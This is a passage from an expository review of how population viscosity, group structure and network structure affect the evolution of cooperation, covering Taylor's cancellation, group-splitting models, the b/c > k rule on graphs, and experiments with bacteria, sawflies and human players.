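For N = 10, σ = 0.5 and s = 0.9, the benefit-to-cost ratio needed for help to spread is 7.2 instead of 10, so help can spread although the altruist recovers only 72% of her cost. The outcome also depends on whether help produces young or keeps adults alive. Pen notes in *Reproductive effort in viscous populations* that when only juveniles disperse, they are less likely than adults to compete with relatives.

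The timing of help can also upset the balance. If each female has k offspring that help one another just before they disperse, Taylor finds that the condition is still b > Nc, but kN individuals now share the benefit. At the threshold, each altruist recovers only 1/k of the cost c.

A population with room to expand can absorb the extra offspring without displacing relatives, but no place can expand indefinitely. According to *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal*, altruism also benefits when relatives disperse in groups and when the sexes disperse at different rates. However, a difference in dispersal between the sexes does not always favor altruism. In one of Taylor's examples, a plant's ovules stay in place and its pollen travels one site. Helping plants two or more sites away then lowers the helper's inclusive fitness, even if the help costs nothing.

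Whitlock and Van Dyken (2011), in *Altruism in viscous populations revisited*, argue that the cancellation is rarely exact even in Taylor's model. Relatedness depends on a group's effective size, which is smaller than its head count if a few members leave most of the offspring. The benefit is still divided by head count, so altruism can evolve, and more easily in more viscous populations.

These exceptions all involve a difference in scale between cooperation and competition. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* states that individuals must cooperate more locally than they compete for cooperation to evolve. Hamilton's rule can include this condition. According to *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994), the rule gives the correct answer if r measures how much more closely the recipient is related to the actor than the actor's local competitors are. Measured that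 way, the other females on the patch in Taylor's model have a relatedness of exactly zero.

### Bacteria under local and global competition

In nature, animals that disperse less live among closer relatives but also face more local competition, so field data seldom separate the effects of relatedness and competition. Biologists in Britain separated them in 2004 in an experiment with the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. When iron is scarce, its cells release siderophores, molecules that bind iron and make it available to any cell nearby. The experiment used a normal strain, whose siderophore is green, and a white mutant that makes none but can use what others release.

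Each population consisted of 12 tubes and began with equal numbers of the two strains. The researchers started each tube from a single clone for high relatedness and from two clones for low relatedness. For global competition, they mixed all 12 cultures after each day's growth and picked colonies at random to start the next round, so more productive tubes contributed more. For local competition, they took the same number of colonies from every tube, which removed the advantage of being in a productive one. They ran each of the four combinations in four populations.

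Cooperators did better under high relatedness and under global competition, and relatedness mattered less when competition was local. These factors and their interaction explained 94% of the variation in the final share of cooperators. Cooperators increased significantly only when relatedness was high and competition was global. The mutants increased in two of the other three treatments, and neither strain increased in the third. The experiment supports the theory well because the researchers set relatedness and competition independently. It did not test how much siderophore a cell would evolve to make, because it used only two fixed strains.

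### Losing in every group and gaining overall

Under global competition, cooperators can become more common in the whole population even if their share falls in every group. Suppose two groups start at the same size, one with 90% cooperators and the other with 10%. Defectors grow faster in both, so the cooperators' shares fall to 80% and 5%. But the first group grows to 1,000 cells and the second to only 200, so cooperators now make up 810 of the 1,200 cells, or 67.5%, up from 50%.

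Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. *Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats* separates the change into the average change within groups, here −7.5 percentage points, and the covariance between a group's composition and its size, here +25 points. Together they give the increase of 17.5 points.

The gain does not last if the groups stay apart, because defectors keep increasing in each one. The groups have to mix and re-form, and the new groups must differ in composition. Biologists have examined the effect in engineered microbes, where they can create these differences by diluting a mixed culture so heavily that only a few cells start each new group. Some groups then contain mostly cooperators by chance. *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations* describes bacteria in which the differences arise without such intervention. These bacteria depend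 on a shared substance to survive a stress that kills cells, and cooperation can recover after defectors have spread or the stress has increased.

### Groups that split

In 2006 Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak proposed a model in which groups multiply. A population consists of m groups, each with at most n members, who play the donation game within their group. At each step one individual reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring joins the same group. If the group then exceeds n members, one of them usually dies. Occasionally the group splits in two instead, and a randomly chosen group disappears, which keeps the number of groups at m. Selection acts only on individuals, but groups of cooperators grow faster and therefore split more often.

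If splits are rare, a single cooperator's descendants must first take over their own group, and that group's descendants must then take over the population. Nowak multiplies the probabilities of these two events. Under weak selection they are

within the group: (1/n) · [1 − β((n − 1)c + b)/2]

among the groups: (1/m) · [1 + β(m − 1)(b − c)/2].

The first is the formula for a well-mixed population of n individuals, in which cooperators are always at a disadvantage. In the second, a group of cooperators has a constant advantage of b − c over a group of defectors. The product exceeds the neutral value 1/(nm) if (m − 1)(b − c) > (n − 1)c + b, which is the same as

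b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2).

If there are many groups, the condition for cooperation to evolve is approximately b/c > 1 + n/m. Larger groups raise the threshold because cooperators have to outcompete more defectors inside their group. Having more groups lowers it because there are then more group replacements in which cooperative groups have an advantage.

| group size n | number of groups m | 1 + n/m | 1 + n/(m − 2) |
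|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.1 | 1.10 |

In a population of ten groups of ten, with b = 3, c = 1 and β = 0.01, a single cooperator has a 9.4% chance of taking over its group, compared with 10% under neutral drift. A group of cooperators then has a 10.9% chance of taking over the population. The cooperator's overall chance is the product, 1.02%, slightly above the neutral 1%. With only two groups, the condition no longer depends on the benefit, and cooperators cannot succeed at any benefit-to-cost ratio.

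The rule assumes weak selection, rare splits and no movement between groups. Migration brings defectors into cooperative groups. If a group receives μ migrants on average during its lifetime, the threshold becomes 1 + μ + n/m. For 100 groups of ten, one migrant per lifetime nearly doubles the threshold, from 1.1 to 2.1.

Another assumption is that a splitting group can replace any other group, however far away. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2020), in *The cancellation effect at the group level*, placed groups in a ring and compared a process in which a new group replaces a neighbouring group with one in which it can replace any group. Migrants move only between neighbouring groups and new groups settle next to their parent group, so cooperative groups tend to have cooperative neighbours. When new groups can replace only their neighbours, cooperative groups mostly replace one another, and Taylor's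 cancellation returns at the level of groups.

Under weak selection, the critical ratio is always higher with local than with global competition when there are more than three groups. With local competition, the ratio depends on how much more closely a cooperator is related to its own group than to the neighbouring group. If relatedness to the neighbouring group is two-thirds of relatedness to its own, about two-thirds of the benefit is lost, although relatedness within groups also tends to be somewhat higher when competition is local. Simulations with stronger selection showed a similar gap. Akdeniz and van Veelen add that the usual method of estimating from data how strongly group structure favours cooperation assumes global competition, so it may greatly overestimate this effect.

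### Communities on a network

Selection among groups can matter even when groups don't split. In *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities*, Pires and Broom (2024) model M communities of Q individuals, with each community at one place on a network. Individuals visit neighbouring places but return home, and the calculations are for the case where they almost never leave. The individuals play public goods games in which contributors pay K to produce a reward V. Only individuals reproduce, and very rarely an individual replaces someone in a neighbouring community.

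Because such replacements are so rare, each community consists entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors before the next one happens. A border between the two kinds of community can change when a cooperator moves into the defecting community and its strategy takes over there, or when a defector does the same in the other direction. The relative odds of these two events are the same at every border, and depend on the payoffs in uniform communities and on how easily each strategy spreads within a community. The shape of the network determines how many borders there are, and so how often something changes, but not which strategy is more likely to gain. The fixation probability therefore depends on M, Q and the game, but not on the shape of the network.

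Under weak selection and with many communities, cooperation evolves in an ordinary public goods game if V − K > (Q − 1)K. The left side is the advantage of a cooperative community over a defecting one, and the right side comes from the defectors' advantage within communities. The condition simplifies to V/K > Q and holds for birth-death updating and several related rules. Under death-birth updating, competition between communities has twice the weight and selection within them is weaker, which halves the threshold to Q/2. In communities of two, death-birth updating removes selection within the community because only one neighbour is left to fill an empty place.

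| game | birth-death, Q = 5 | birth-death, Q = 20 | death-birth, Q = 5 | death-birth, Q = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary public goods game | 5 | 20 | 2.5 | 10 |
| contributors get nothing from their own contribution | none | none | 4 | 19 |
| contributors split one fixed cost, everyone gets V | 2.3 | 3.6 | 0.98 | 1.7 |

Pires and Broom emphasise that cooperation can evolve in communities of any size if the reward is high enough. This is unsurprising for the ordinary game under birth-death updating, because the condition V/K > Q means that a contributor's own share of the reward, V/Q, exceeds the cost K. This is equivalent to Taylor's condition b/N > c. If contributors get nothing back from their own contribution, as in the donation game, no reward is large enough under birth-death updating. Under death-birth updating the threshold is Q − 1, and cooperation does evolve at a net cost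 to the individual.

That threshold assumes many communities. When Q = 5, it is 4 for many communities, 4.6 for ten, and 16, or (Q − 1)², for two. By contrast, in a game in which cooperators share an existing resource and defectors fight over it, cooperation requires the ratio of reward to cost to be below a critical value.

### Sawfly larvae defending in groups

In all these public goods games, larger groups make cooperation harder. Most experimental evidence for this effect comes from microbes. *Group Size Dependent Selection for Cooperation Versus Freeloading in Collective Chemical Defence* (Van Meyel, Ritter and colleagues, 2026) tested for it in an insect, the pine sawfly *Neodiprion sertifer*. The larvae feed in groups of five to more than a hundred. When a predator approaches, they raise their heads and tails in a U shape, and some also release a sticky, resin-rich fluid from the mouth.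 The fluid protects the group, but a larva that repeatedly loses it grows more slowly.

The team formed groups of 5 and of 20 larvae and removed the fluid from half of the groups by pressing the larvae with a cotton swab. They put one group of each of the four kinds near each of ten wood ant nests, 2 to 5 metres from an ant trail, and counted the survivors after seven hours. Depletion reduced survival, and the reduction was significantly greater in groups of 5 than in groups of 20 (p = 0.0002 for the interaction). Depletion did not affect how often larvae adopted the U posture, which suggests that the missing fluid caused the lower survival.

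In a separate experiment, the team raised larvae from 16 families in groups of 3, 10 and 20. After a simulated attack, larvae in the groups of 3 were the most likely to release fluid. The number of larvae per group that released fluid did not differ significantly between group sizes, as one would expect if a fixed number of defenders is enough. Larvae in larger groups did not develop more slowly, weigh less as pupae or lay fewer eggs as adults, so harm from crowding does not explain why they were less likely to release fluid. But all the larvae had unlimited food, which may have hidden such harm.

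These results show that group defence matters more to small groups, as the theory requires. They do not provide a critical ratio, because the team removed the fluid from whole groups and did not measure what a single larva gains or loses by withholding its own. The experiment also followed survival for hours, not inheritance over generations. In the wild, the groups consist mainly of relatives, so a larva's defence also benefits its kin.

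### Is group selection a form of kin selection?

In the 1960s, some biologists explained helpful behaviour by its benefit to the group or the species. George Williams and John Maynard Smith objected that selfish individuals would spread within each group faster than selection between groups could remove them. Group selection returned in the following decades in a more careful form, usually called multilevel selection, which counts selection within groups and between groups separately. Many biologists regard this as another way of describing kin selection. *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* takes the same position.

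Suppose that payoffs are additive, groups are large, and each cooperator gives up c to provide a benefit b that its group shares equally. Let r be the share of the population's total variation in strategy that lies between groups. Selection between groups then contributes (b − c)r, and selection within groups contributes −c(1 − r). The sum is rb − c, which is positive exactly when Hamilton's rule holds.

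In the earlier example of two groups with 90% and 10% cooperators, a cooperator's groupmate cooperates with probability 0.82 and a defector's with probability 0.18, so r is 0.64. With b = 2 and c = 1, the between-group part is 0.64 and the within-group part is −0.36, for a total of 0.28. Hamilton's rule gives the same total, 0.64 × 2 − 1 = 0.28.

Traulsen and Nowak questioned whether kin selection was an appropriate interpretation of their model. Yet Nowak notes that its payoffs have the same form as those of a game between relatives with r = m/(m + n), which makes 1/r equal to 1 + n/m. Ten groups of ten correspond to a relatedness of 1/2, and 100 groups of ten to 0.91. So the rule 1 + n/m is not evidence that group selection can do something that kin selection cannot. The model's contribution is to show how group size, the number of groups and migration determine the threshold.

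The translation is harder when payoffs are not additive, as in the bands of three described earlier. Van Veelen (2020) argues in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* that not all group selection is kin selection. This dispute, like the one over Hamilton's rule, depends on whether b and c may be recalculated for each population.

*Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) reviewed 94 studies of these models, 68 of which discussed whether the two theories are equivalent. Of those 68, 3 denied it outright, 12 accepted it without reservation, 14 held that the mathematics is the same but the explanations differ, and 39 held that the answer depends on the case. Only one reviewer classified the studies, so the exact numbers depend on that person's judgement, but outright rejection is clearly rare.

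Martins and Nomura also distinguish two meanings of multilevel selection. In some models, an individual's success depends on its group, and the outcome is a change in the share of cooperators, as in the tubes of bacteria. In others, groups themselves reproduce and die out, and the outcome is a change in the number of groups of each kind. Traulsen and Nowak's model has elements of both, because individuals reproduce at every step but a cooperative strategy reaches other groups only when its own group splits.

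## Neighbours on a regular network

Many populations have no separate groups. A tree competes with the trees around it, and each of those has neighbours of its own. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May simulated such a population by placing players of the Prisoner's Dilemma on a square lattice. Each player played with its neighbours and then copied the most successful one. Cooperators would have died out in a well-mixed population, but on the lattice they survived by forming clusters in which they helped one another. Wang and colleagues trace the mathematical study of cooperation on networks to these simulations.

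The simulations gave no general threshold. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found one for regular networks, in which everyone has the same number of neighbours. This number, k, is the degree of the network: 2 for a ring and 4 for a square lattice. A cooperator gives b to each neighbour at a cost of c each, so it earns bi − ck if i of its neighbours cooperate. A defector with i cooperating neighbours earns bi. In a large population with death-birth updating and weak selection, selection favours cooperation if

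b/c > k.

### The edge of a cluster on a ring

The ring is the easiest network to analyse. The descendants of a single cooperator always form one unbroken row, so the outcome depends only on what happens at the two ends of the row. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs near one end are these:

| | next-to-last cooperator | last cooperator | first defector | second defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperating neighbours | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
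| payoff | 2b − 2c = 4 | b − 2c = 1 | b = 3 | 0 |

Under death-birth updating, the row changes length when one of the two individuals at the border dies. If the first defector dies, the last cooperator (payoff 1) competes with the second defector (payoff 0) to fill the empty place. If the last cooperator dies, the next-to-last cooperator (payoff 4) competes with the first defector (payoff 3). In both cases the cooperator's payoff exceeds the defector's by b − 2c, so the row tends to grow if b/c > 2.

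Under birth-death updating, the row grows when the last cooperator's offspring replaces the first defector, and shrinks when the reverse happens. The last cooperator earns 1 and the first defector earns 3. Each has exactly one cooperating neighbour, so the defector earns 2c more however large b is. Pairwise comparison compares the same two individuals, with the same result.

Under imitation, an individual reconsidering its strategy also counts its own payoff. The first defector chooses among its own payoff of 3 and its neighbours' payoffs of 1 and 0, and the cooperator's 1 is below the average of the three. The last cooperator chooses among its own payoff of 1 and its neighbours' payoffs of 4 and 3, and the defector's 3 is above the average. Defection is therefore more likely to spread than cooperation. The same calculation for any b and c shows that the row of cooperators tends to grow only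 if b/c > 4.

### Pair approximation

On networks where each individual has more neighbours, clusters break into pieces of many shapes, and exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Ohtsuki and colleagues instead used pair approximation, which tracks only pairs of neighbours. It describes the population by the share of cooperators, x, and the probability q<sub>C</sub> that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates. The same probability for a defector's neighbour, q<sub>D</sub>, follows from these two. Pair approximation assumes that individuals two steps away affect an individual's strategy only through the neighbour between them.

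Under weak selection, q<sub>C</sub> changes much faster than x. The share x changes systematically only because of the game, at a rate proportional to β. But q<sub>C</sub> changes even if β is zero, because offspring settle next to their parents. Local clustering therefore reaches a steady level before x has changed much.

To find that level, count the pairs of neighbouring cooperators. When a cooperator's offspring replaces a dead defector, it always has one cooperating neighbour, its parent. Each of its other k − 1 neighbours cooperates with probability q<sub>D</sub>, so the network gains 1 + (k − 1)q<sub>D</sub> pairs on average. When a defector's offspring replaces a dead cooperator, the network loses (k − 1)q<sub>C</sub> pairs. With almost no selection, the two kinds of replacement are equally common, so gains and losses balance when

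q<sub>C</sub> − q<sub>D</sub> = 1/(k − 1).

Links between cooperators and defectors must also give the same total counted from either side, which means that x(1 − q<sub>C</sub>) = (1 − x)q<sub>D</sub>. Together the two equations give

q<sub>C</sub> = (k − 2)x/(k − 1) + 1/(k − 1).

For a network of degree 4, the probabilities are these:

| share of cooperators, x | a cooperator's neighbour cooperates | a defector's neighbour cooperates |
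|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 40% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% |

Even when only one individual in a hundred cooperates, about a third of a cooperator's neighbours do too.

The threshold comes from comparing a cooperator and a defector that compete for an empty place. Both received the same from the individual that died there, so any difference in what they receive comes from their other k − 1 neighbours. Among these, the cooperator has on average (k − 1)(q<sub>C</sub> − q<sub>D</sub>) = 1 more cooperator than the defector has. It therefore receives b more but loses ck by cooperating, so it has the advantage if b > ck. The share x cancels, as in the derivation of Hamilton's rule.

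Pair approximation strictly applies only to infinite networks without loops, so Ohtsuki and colleagues checked the rule in simulations with 100 and 500 individuals and degrees from 2 to 10, running each case a million times. A benefit-to-cost ratio above k was necessary but not always sufficient, and the results matched the rule more closely in the larger population. The rule also held fairly well on networks where individuals have different numbers of neighbours, with k as the average. Chen (2013), in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, later proved the thresholds for death-birth updating and imitation on large regular networks without the approximation.

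### Why the update rule matters

All four update rules produce the same clustering, but their thresholds differ. Under birth-death updating, as on the ring, a cooperator competes with a defector that receives equal help. Among their other k − 1 neighbours, the cooperator has one more cooperator than the defector does, but the defector also has the cooperator itself as a neighbour.

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, derived the rate at which x changes under each rule. In every case it is x(1 − x) multiplied by a positive constant and one of these factors:

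| update rule | factor | critical b/c | for k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| death-birth | b − kc | k | 4 |
| imitation | b − (k + 2)c | k + 2 | 6 |
| birth-death | −c | none | none |
| pairwise comparison | −c | none | none |

The 2 in the imitation threshold can be interpreted as the effect of linking each individual to itself. Imitation is the same as death-birth updating on a network with these links, and each one adds 2 to the degree because both its ends are at the same individual.

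Ohtsuki and Nowak also show that moving any game from a well-mixed population to a regular network has the same effect as changing its payoffs. Let R be the payoff to each of two cooperators, P the payoff to each of two defectors, S the payoff to a cooperator facing a defector, and T the payoff to a defector facing a cooperator. Under death-birth updating with k of at least 3, the network adds to S and subtracts from T the amount

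m = [(k + 1)(R − P) + S − T] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)].

In a donation game with b = 6, c = 1 and k = 4, m is 1.8. This raises a cooperator's payoff against a defector from −1 to an effective 0.8, and lowers a defector's payoff against a cooperator from 6 to an effective 4.2. Cooperating is then better by 0.8 whatever the opponent does.

In other versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators can coexist with defectors or take over only if they are common enough to begin with. With R = 5, S = 0, T = 8 and P = 1 on a network of degree 3, cooperators increase only until they make up half the population. With R = 15, S = 0, T = 16 and P = 8 on the same network, they take over only if they already make up more than five-sevenths of the population.

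### Is it kin selection?

Ohtsuki and colleagues noticed that their rule resembles Hamilton's, b/c > 1/r, with 1/k in place of relatedness. They wrote, "The fewer friends I have the more strongly my fate is bound to theirs." In 2007, kin selection theorists replied that the rule is a case of Hamilton's, but that relatedness in this case is not 1/k. Lehmann, Keller and Sumpter, in *The evolution of helping and harming on graphs*, analysed the network results using inclusive fitness theory.

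A calculation like Taylor's for patches shows how this works. The relatedness of neighbours is q<sub>C</sub> − q<sub>D</sub>, which equals 1/(k − 1). On a large network without short loops, each further step multiplies relatedness by 1/(k − 1) again, so for k = 4 it is 1/3 between neighbours and 1/9 between individuals two steps apart. If help caused no extra competition between neighbours, the critical ratio would be k − 1, which is 3 for k = 4.

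Under death-birth updating, a neighbour that receives help is more likely to win the empty places next to it. This makes the other individuals around those places less likely to win them. These individuals are two steps from the neighbour and up to three from the helper. Averaging relatedness over random walks from the helper, including walks that double back, counts everyone affected in the right proportions. A walk of two steps returns to its start with probability 1/4 and otherwise ends two steps away, so the average is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/9 = 1/3. For three steps, the average is 1/6.

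Each unit of benefit therefore counts as 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6. The cost makes the helper less likely to win places, which benefits individuals two steps away, so each unit of cost counts as 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Selection favours help if b/6 > 2c/3, or b/c > 4.

Under birth-death updating, extra offspring displace the parent's own neighbours. The benefit is weighted by the relatedness one step away minus the average relatedness after two steps, which is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. This is Taylor's cancellation again, leaving only the cost.

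One reply is that kin selection is a way of calculating, not a separate cause. Fletcher and Doebeli (2008), in *A simple explanation for altruism*, describe the rival theories as "fitness accounting techniques" applied to similar situations. Their own method distinguishes between the payoffs an individual gets from its own behaviour and from the behaviour of others. In the network model, help from the one additional cooperating neighbour can cover the cost of altruism, and the strategies may spread by imitation among people who share no recent ancestor.

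Both descriptions give the same thresholds, so no experiment of this kind could distinguish them. The kin-selection version explains more about the update rules, because it shows why the same clustering leads to a threshold under one rule and none under another. Counting cooperating neighbours is simpler and doesn't suggest that neighbours must be family. Calling 1/k the relatedness is a mistake, since relatedness alone would give the same threshold under every update rule.

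### Finite populations

The k threshold is exact only for an infinitely large population. For a regular network of N individuals under death-birth updating, the critical ratio is

(b/c)\* = (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

With N = 100 and k = 4, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio is 98/(25 − 2) = 4.26. Weak selection has only a small effect on the fixation probability. By Chen's formula, with c = 1 and β = 0.001, a single cooperator takes over with probability 0.99% if b = 4 and 1.03% if b = 5, compared with 1% for a neutral mutant.

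In a population of 100, the threshold rises quickly with the number of neighbours:

| degree k | 2 | 4 | 10 | 25 | 40 | 49 | 50 | 60 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| critical b/c | 2.04 | 4.26 | 12.25 | 49 | 196 | 2,401 | none | −294 | −99 |

The denominator N/k − 2 is zero when each individual has N/2 neighbours and negative when each has more. In the kin-selection calculation, N/k − 2 measures how much more closely a cooperator is related to its neighbours than to the individuals who lose places because of its help. When it is negative, helping a neighbour mostly harms closer relatives, so no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. When everyone is linked to everyone else (k = N − 1), the formula gives −(N − 1), as in a well-mixed population.

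Cooperation is also harder to favour in small populations. On a network of degree 4, the threshold benefit-to-cost ratio is 7 for 16 individuals and 16 for ten, and no ratio is high enough for eight or fewer. The threshold is higher under imitation, for which Chen's condition gives 6.6 for 100 individuals and 14.3 for 16 at the same degree.

The formula assumes that the first cooperators appear at random positions. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs*, calculated the threshold for every possible starting arrangement. Two adjacent cooperators have a slightly lower threshold than one, for example 6.6 instead of 7 on a 4 × 4 lattice whose opposite edges are joined. In some small networks a single cooperator has no threshold but a well-placed group does, and in others adding cooperators removes the threshold. On large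 networks the arrangement hardly matters, and under birth-death updating no arrangement makes selection favour cooperation.

### Experiments with people

Ohtsuki and colleagues suggested testing the rule by having people play the Prisoner's Dilemma on networks. Several teams have done so, usually by comparing people who keep the same neighbours with people whose neighbours change every round. Clusters of cooperators can last only when neighbours are fixed, so if the network matters, people with fixed neighbours should cooperate more.

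Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, recruited 400 biology students in Germany and divided them into 25 groups of 16. Each group played 25 rounds on a 4 × 4 lattice with opposite edges joined, so everyone had four neighbours. In each round, a student chose either to cooperate or to defect with all four neighbours, and afterwards saw their choices and earnings. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each and two defectors €0.10 each. A defector facing a cooperator earned €0.40, and the cooperator earned nothing. Subtracting €0.10 from every payoff turns this into a donation game with b = €0.30 and c = €0.10, a ratio of 3.

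In the 15 groups with fixed neighbours, 70.0% cooperated at first, compared with 70.6% in the ten groups with changing neighbours. Cooperation then declined in both, with no significant difference between them. The students often switched strategy for no visible reason. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 28% of the time, based on only 45 cases, and defectors surrounded by defectors cooperated 25% of the time, based on 1,400 cases. Traulsen and colleagues argue that this frequent switching breaks up clusters before they can have an effect. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the 400 students' decisions and found that they updated their strategies in the same way whether their neighbours were fixed or changing.

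*The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a comment on the experiment, raised the further possibility that 25 rounds were too few. In one version of its simulations, the average payoff fell at first and recovered only after about 40 rounds. The comment recommended running at least 60 rounds or changing the payoffs.

In 2012, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues reported a much larger experiment in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*. They had 1,229 high-school students in Spain play at the same time, 625 on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each and 604 on a network where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. Two cooperators earned 7 each, a defector facing a cooperator earned 10, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing. The students played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours and then 59 with changing ones.

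With fixed neighbours, cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30% on both networks. It started at about 30% in the rounds with changing neighbours, perhaps only because the same students played both parts and had already learned to defect. The students' choices did not depend on how much their neighbours earned. Those who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours had cooperated, while those who had just defected were, if anything, less likely to cooperate in that case. Researchers call this moody conditional cooperation. Gracia-Lázaro (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, had already found in a model that a population mixing such players with steady cooperators and defectors would cooperate equally on any network.

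### Testing b/c > k directly

In 2014 Rand, Nowak (one of the discoverers of the rule) and colleagues varied both b/c and k in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*. They placed players on a ring and linked each to the nearest one, two or three players on either side, so k was 2, 4 or 6. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour. Players saw what their neighbours chose and earned.

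In the first experiment, 109 people at Yale University played 50 rounds in groups of about eight, with b/c = 6 and k = 2. With fixed neighbours, cooperation stayed high and showed no significant trend. When the experimenters reshuffled positions every round, cooperation declined. In the second half, it was significantly higher with fixed neighbours (p = 0.039).

In the second experiment, 1,163 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, played 15 rounds in groups of about 24. The team combined b/c ratios of 2, 4 and 6 with the three values of k, and b/c exceeded k in three of the nine combinations.

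| | b/c > k | b/c ≤ k |
|---|---|---|
| cooperation in the second half | stable (p = 0.838 for a trend) | falling (p = 0.028) |
| assortment of cooperators | significantly above zero | not significantly above zero |
| defectors earned more than cooperators | not significantly (p = 0.152) | yes (p < 0.001) |
| cooperators surrounded by cooperators who defected | 5.1% | 14.1% |

Cooperation in the last round was higher when b/c exceeded k than when b/c equalled k (p = 0.034), but did not differ significantly between treatments where b/c equalled k and those where it was lower. The advantage remained after the team controlled for b/c itself (p = 0.047), but disappeared when they reshuffled the neighbours.

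The sharp change at k is the strongest evidence for the rule, although some of the p-values are close to 0.05. The groups were small, but using finite-size thresholds for death-birth updating does not change the classification. For groups of 24, the thresholds are 2.2, 5.5 and 11 for k = 2, 4 and 6, and the same three combinations exceed them. At k = 4, b/c = 6 exceeds the threshold only narrowly, and would not in groups of 20 or fewer.

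The results fit imitation less well, even though players could keep their own strategy, as the imitation rule assumes. Two of the three successful combinations would lie exactly on the imitation threshold of k + 2. The finite-size condition is stricter still and would require b/c > 13 for groups of eight in the first experiment, where the actual ratio was 6.

### Do the experiments conflict?

Most earlier experiments used ratios at or below k, so the rule predicts their negative results. For games other than the donation game, Rand and colleagues replaced b/c with (R + T − S − P)/(T + P − R − S), which equals b/c in the donation game. For the payoffs used in Spain, this ratio is 17/3, or 5.67. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010) had used the same ratio on a lattice with eight neighbours. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods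 Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011) compared five network shapes and found no significant difference in contributions. In an experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel, one network had a ratio above k, but participants had to work out the payoffs as they played.

| experiment | b/c or equivalent | k | above k? | did the network help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 3 | 4 | no | no |
| Suri and Watts | 2.67 | 5 | no | no |
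| Grujić and colleagues, 2010 | 5.67 | 8 | no | no |
| Kirchkamp and Nagel | 5 | 4 | yes | no |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 5.67 | 4 | yes | no |
| Rand and colleagues, first experiment | 6 | 2 | yes | yes |

Traulsen and colleagues' result thus does not conflict with the rule. The benefit-to-cost ratio in their groups of 16 was even further below the threshold than the table suggests, because the finite-size formula gives a threshold of 7. The ratio may also explain why their students switched strategy so often. Rand and colleagues suggest that the students correctly judged that the game did not favour cooperation.

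The large experiment in Spain conflicts with the theory. For its payoffs and k = 4, the network equation of Ohtsuki and Nowak predicts a stable mixture with 83% cooperators under death-birth updating and 45% under imitation, but the lattice ended with about 30%. Rand and colleagues point out that the experiment had only one group on each network, which gives two independent observations however many students took part. They also suggest that high-school students may experiment more than older players. Spontaneous switching at the 5.1% rate in their own data raises the critical ratio from 2 to 3.35 for k = 2 and from 4 to 4.99 for k = 4. But this explanation is speculative unless the students in Spain switched much more often than that.

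Another possible explanation is that people do not imitate successful neighbours, as the students' indifference to earnings suggests, but cooperate as long as they don't lose by it. If b/c is above k, one cooperating neighbour is enough to cover the whole cost of cooperating, so these people would also stop cooperating when b/c fell to about k. Rand and colleagues mention this possibility, but it does not explain the Spanish result, because a cooperator there could never earn less than zero, which is what everyone earned if all defected.

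People may also learn from their own payoffs. In *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, simulated players who did so cooperated more when their neighbours were fixed if b/c was 6 and k was 2, but not if b/c was 2. The match between the rule and the experiments is therefore weak evidence that people update their strategies as the theory assumes.

Clusters also need neighbours who stay in place. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015), people could move around a grid with empty places while they played. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, because the people at the edges stopped cooperating once defectors exploited them.

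## Networks of any shape

In most real networks, such as a village or a school of dolphins, some individuals have many partners and others only one or two. The rule b/c > k, where k is the average number of neighbours, then only roughly approximates the threshold for cooperation. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, found the exact threshold for any network under death-birth updating and weak selection.

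Their model averages an individual's payoff over its neighbours instead of adding it up. A cooperator therefore pays c in total, however many neighbours it has, and a neighbour with d neighbours receives b/d from it. Averaging makes no difference on a regular network, because it divides b and c by the same number, but it can matter a great deal on an irregular one.

### Tracing strategies back

Suppose first that the game has no effect on fitness. Each individual then inherited its strategy from a randomly chosen neighbour, who inherited it from one of its own neighbours, and so on, so a line of ancestry traced backward in time is a random walk on the network. The walks from any two individuals eventually meet at a common ancestor. If they have met since the first cooperator appeared, the two individuals have the same strategy. Otherwise, they descend from different members of the original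 population, one of whom may have been the cooperator.

The coalescence time τ<sub>ij</sub> is the expected number of steps before walks from i and j meet, if at each step one of the two walks, picked at random, moves. It is zero if i and j are the same individual, and otherwise

τ<sub>ij</sub> = 1 + ½ Σ<sub>k</sub> (p<sub>ik</sub>τ<sub>kj</sub> + p<sub>jk</sub>τ<sub>ik</sub>),

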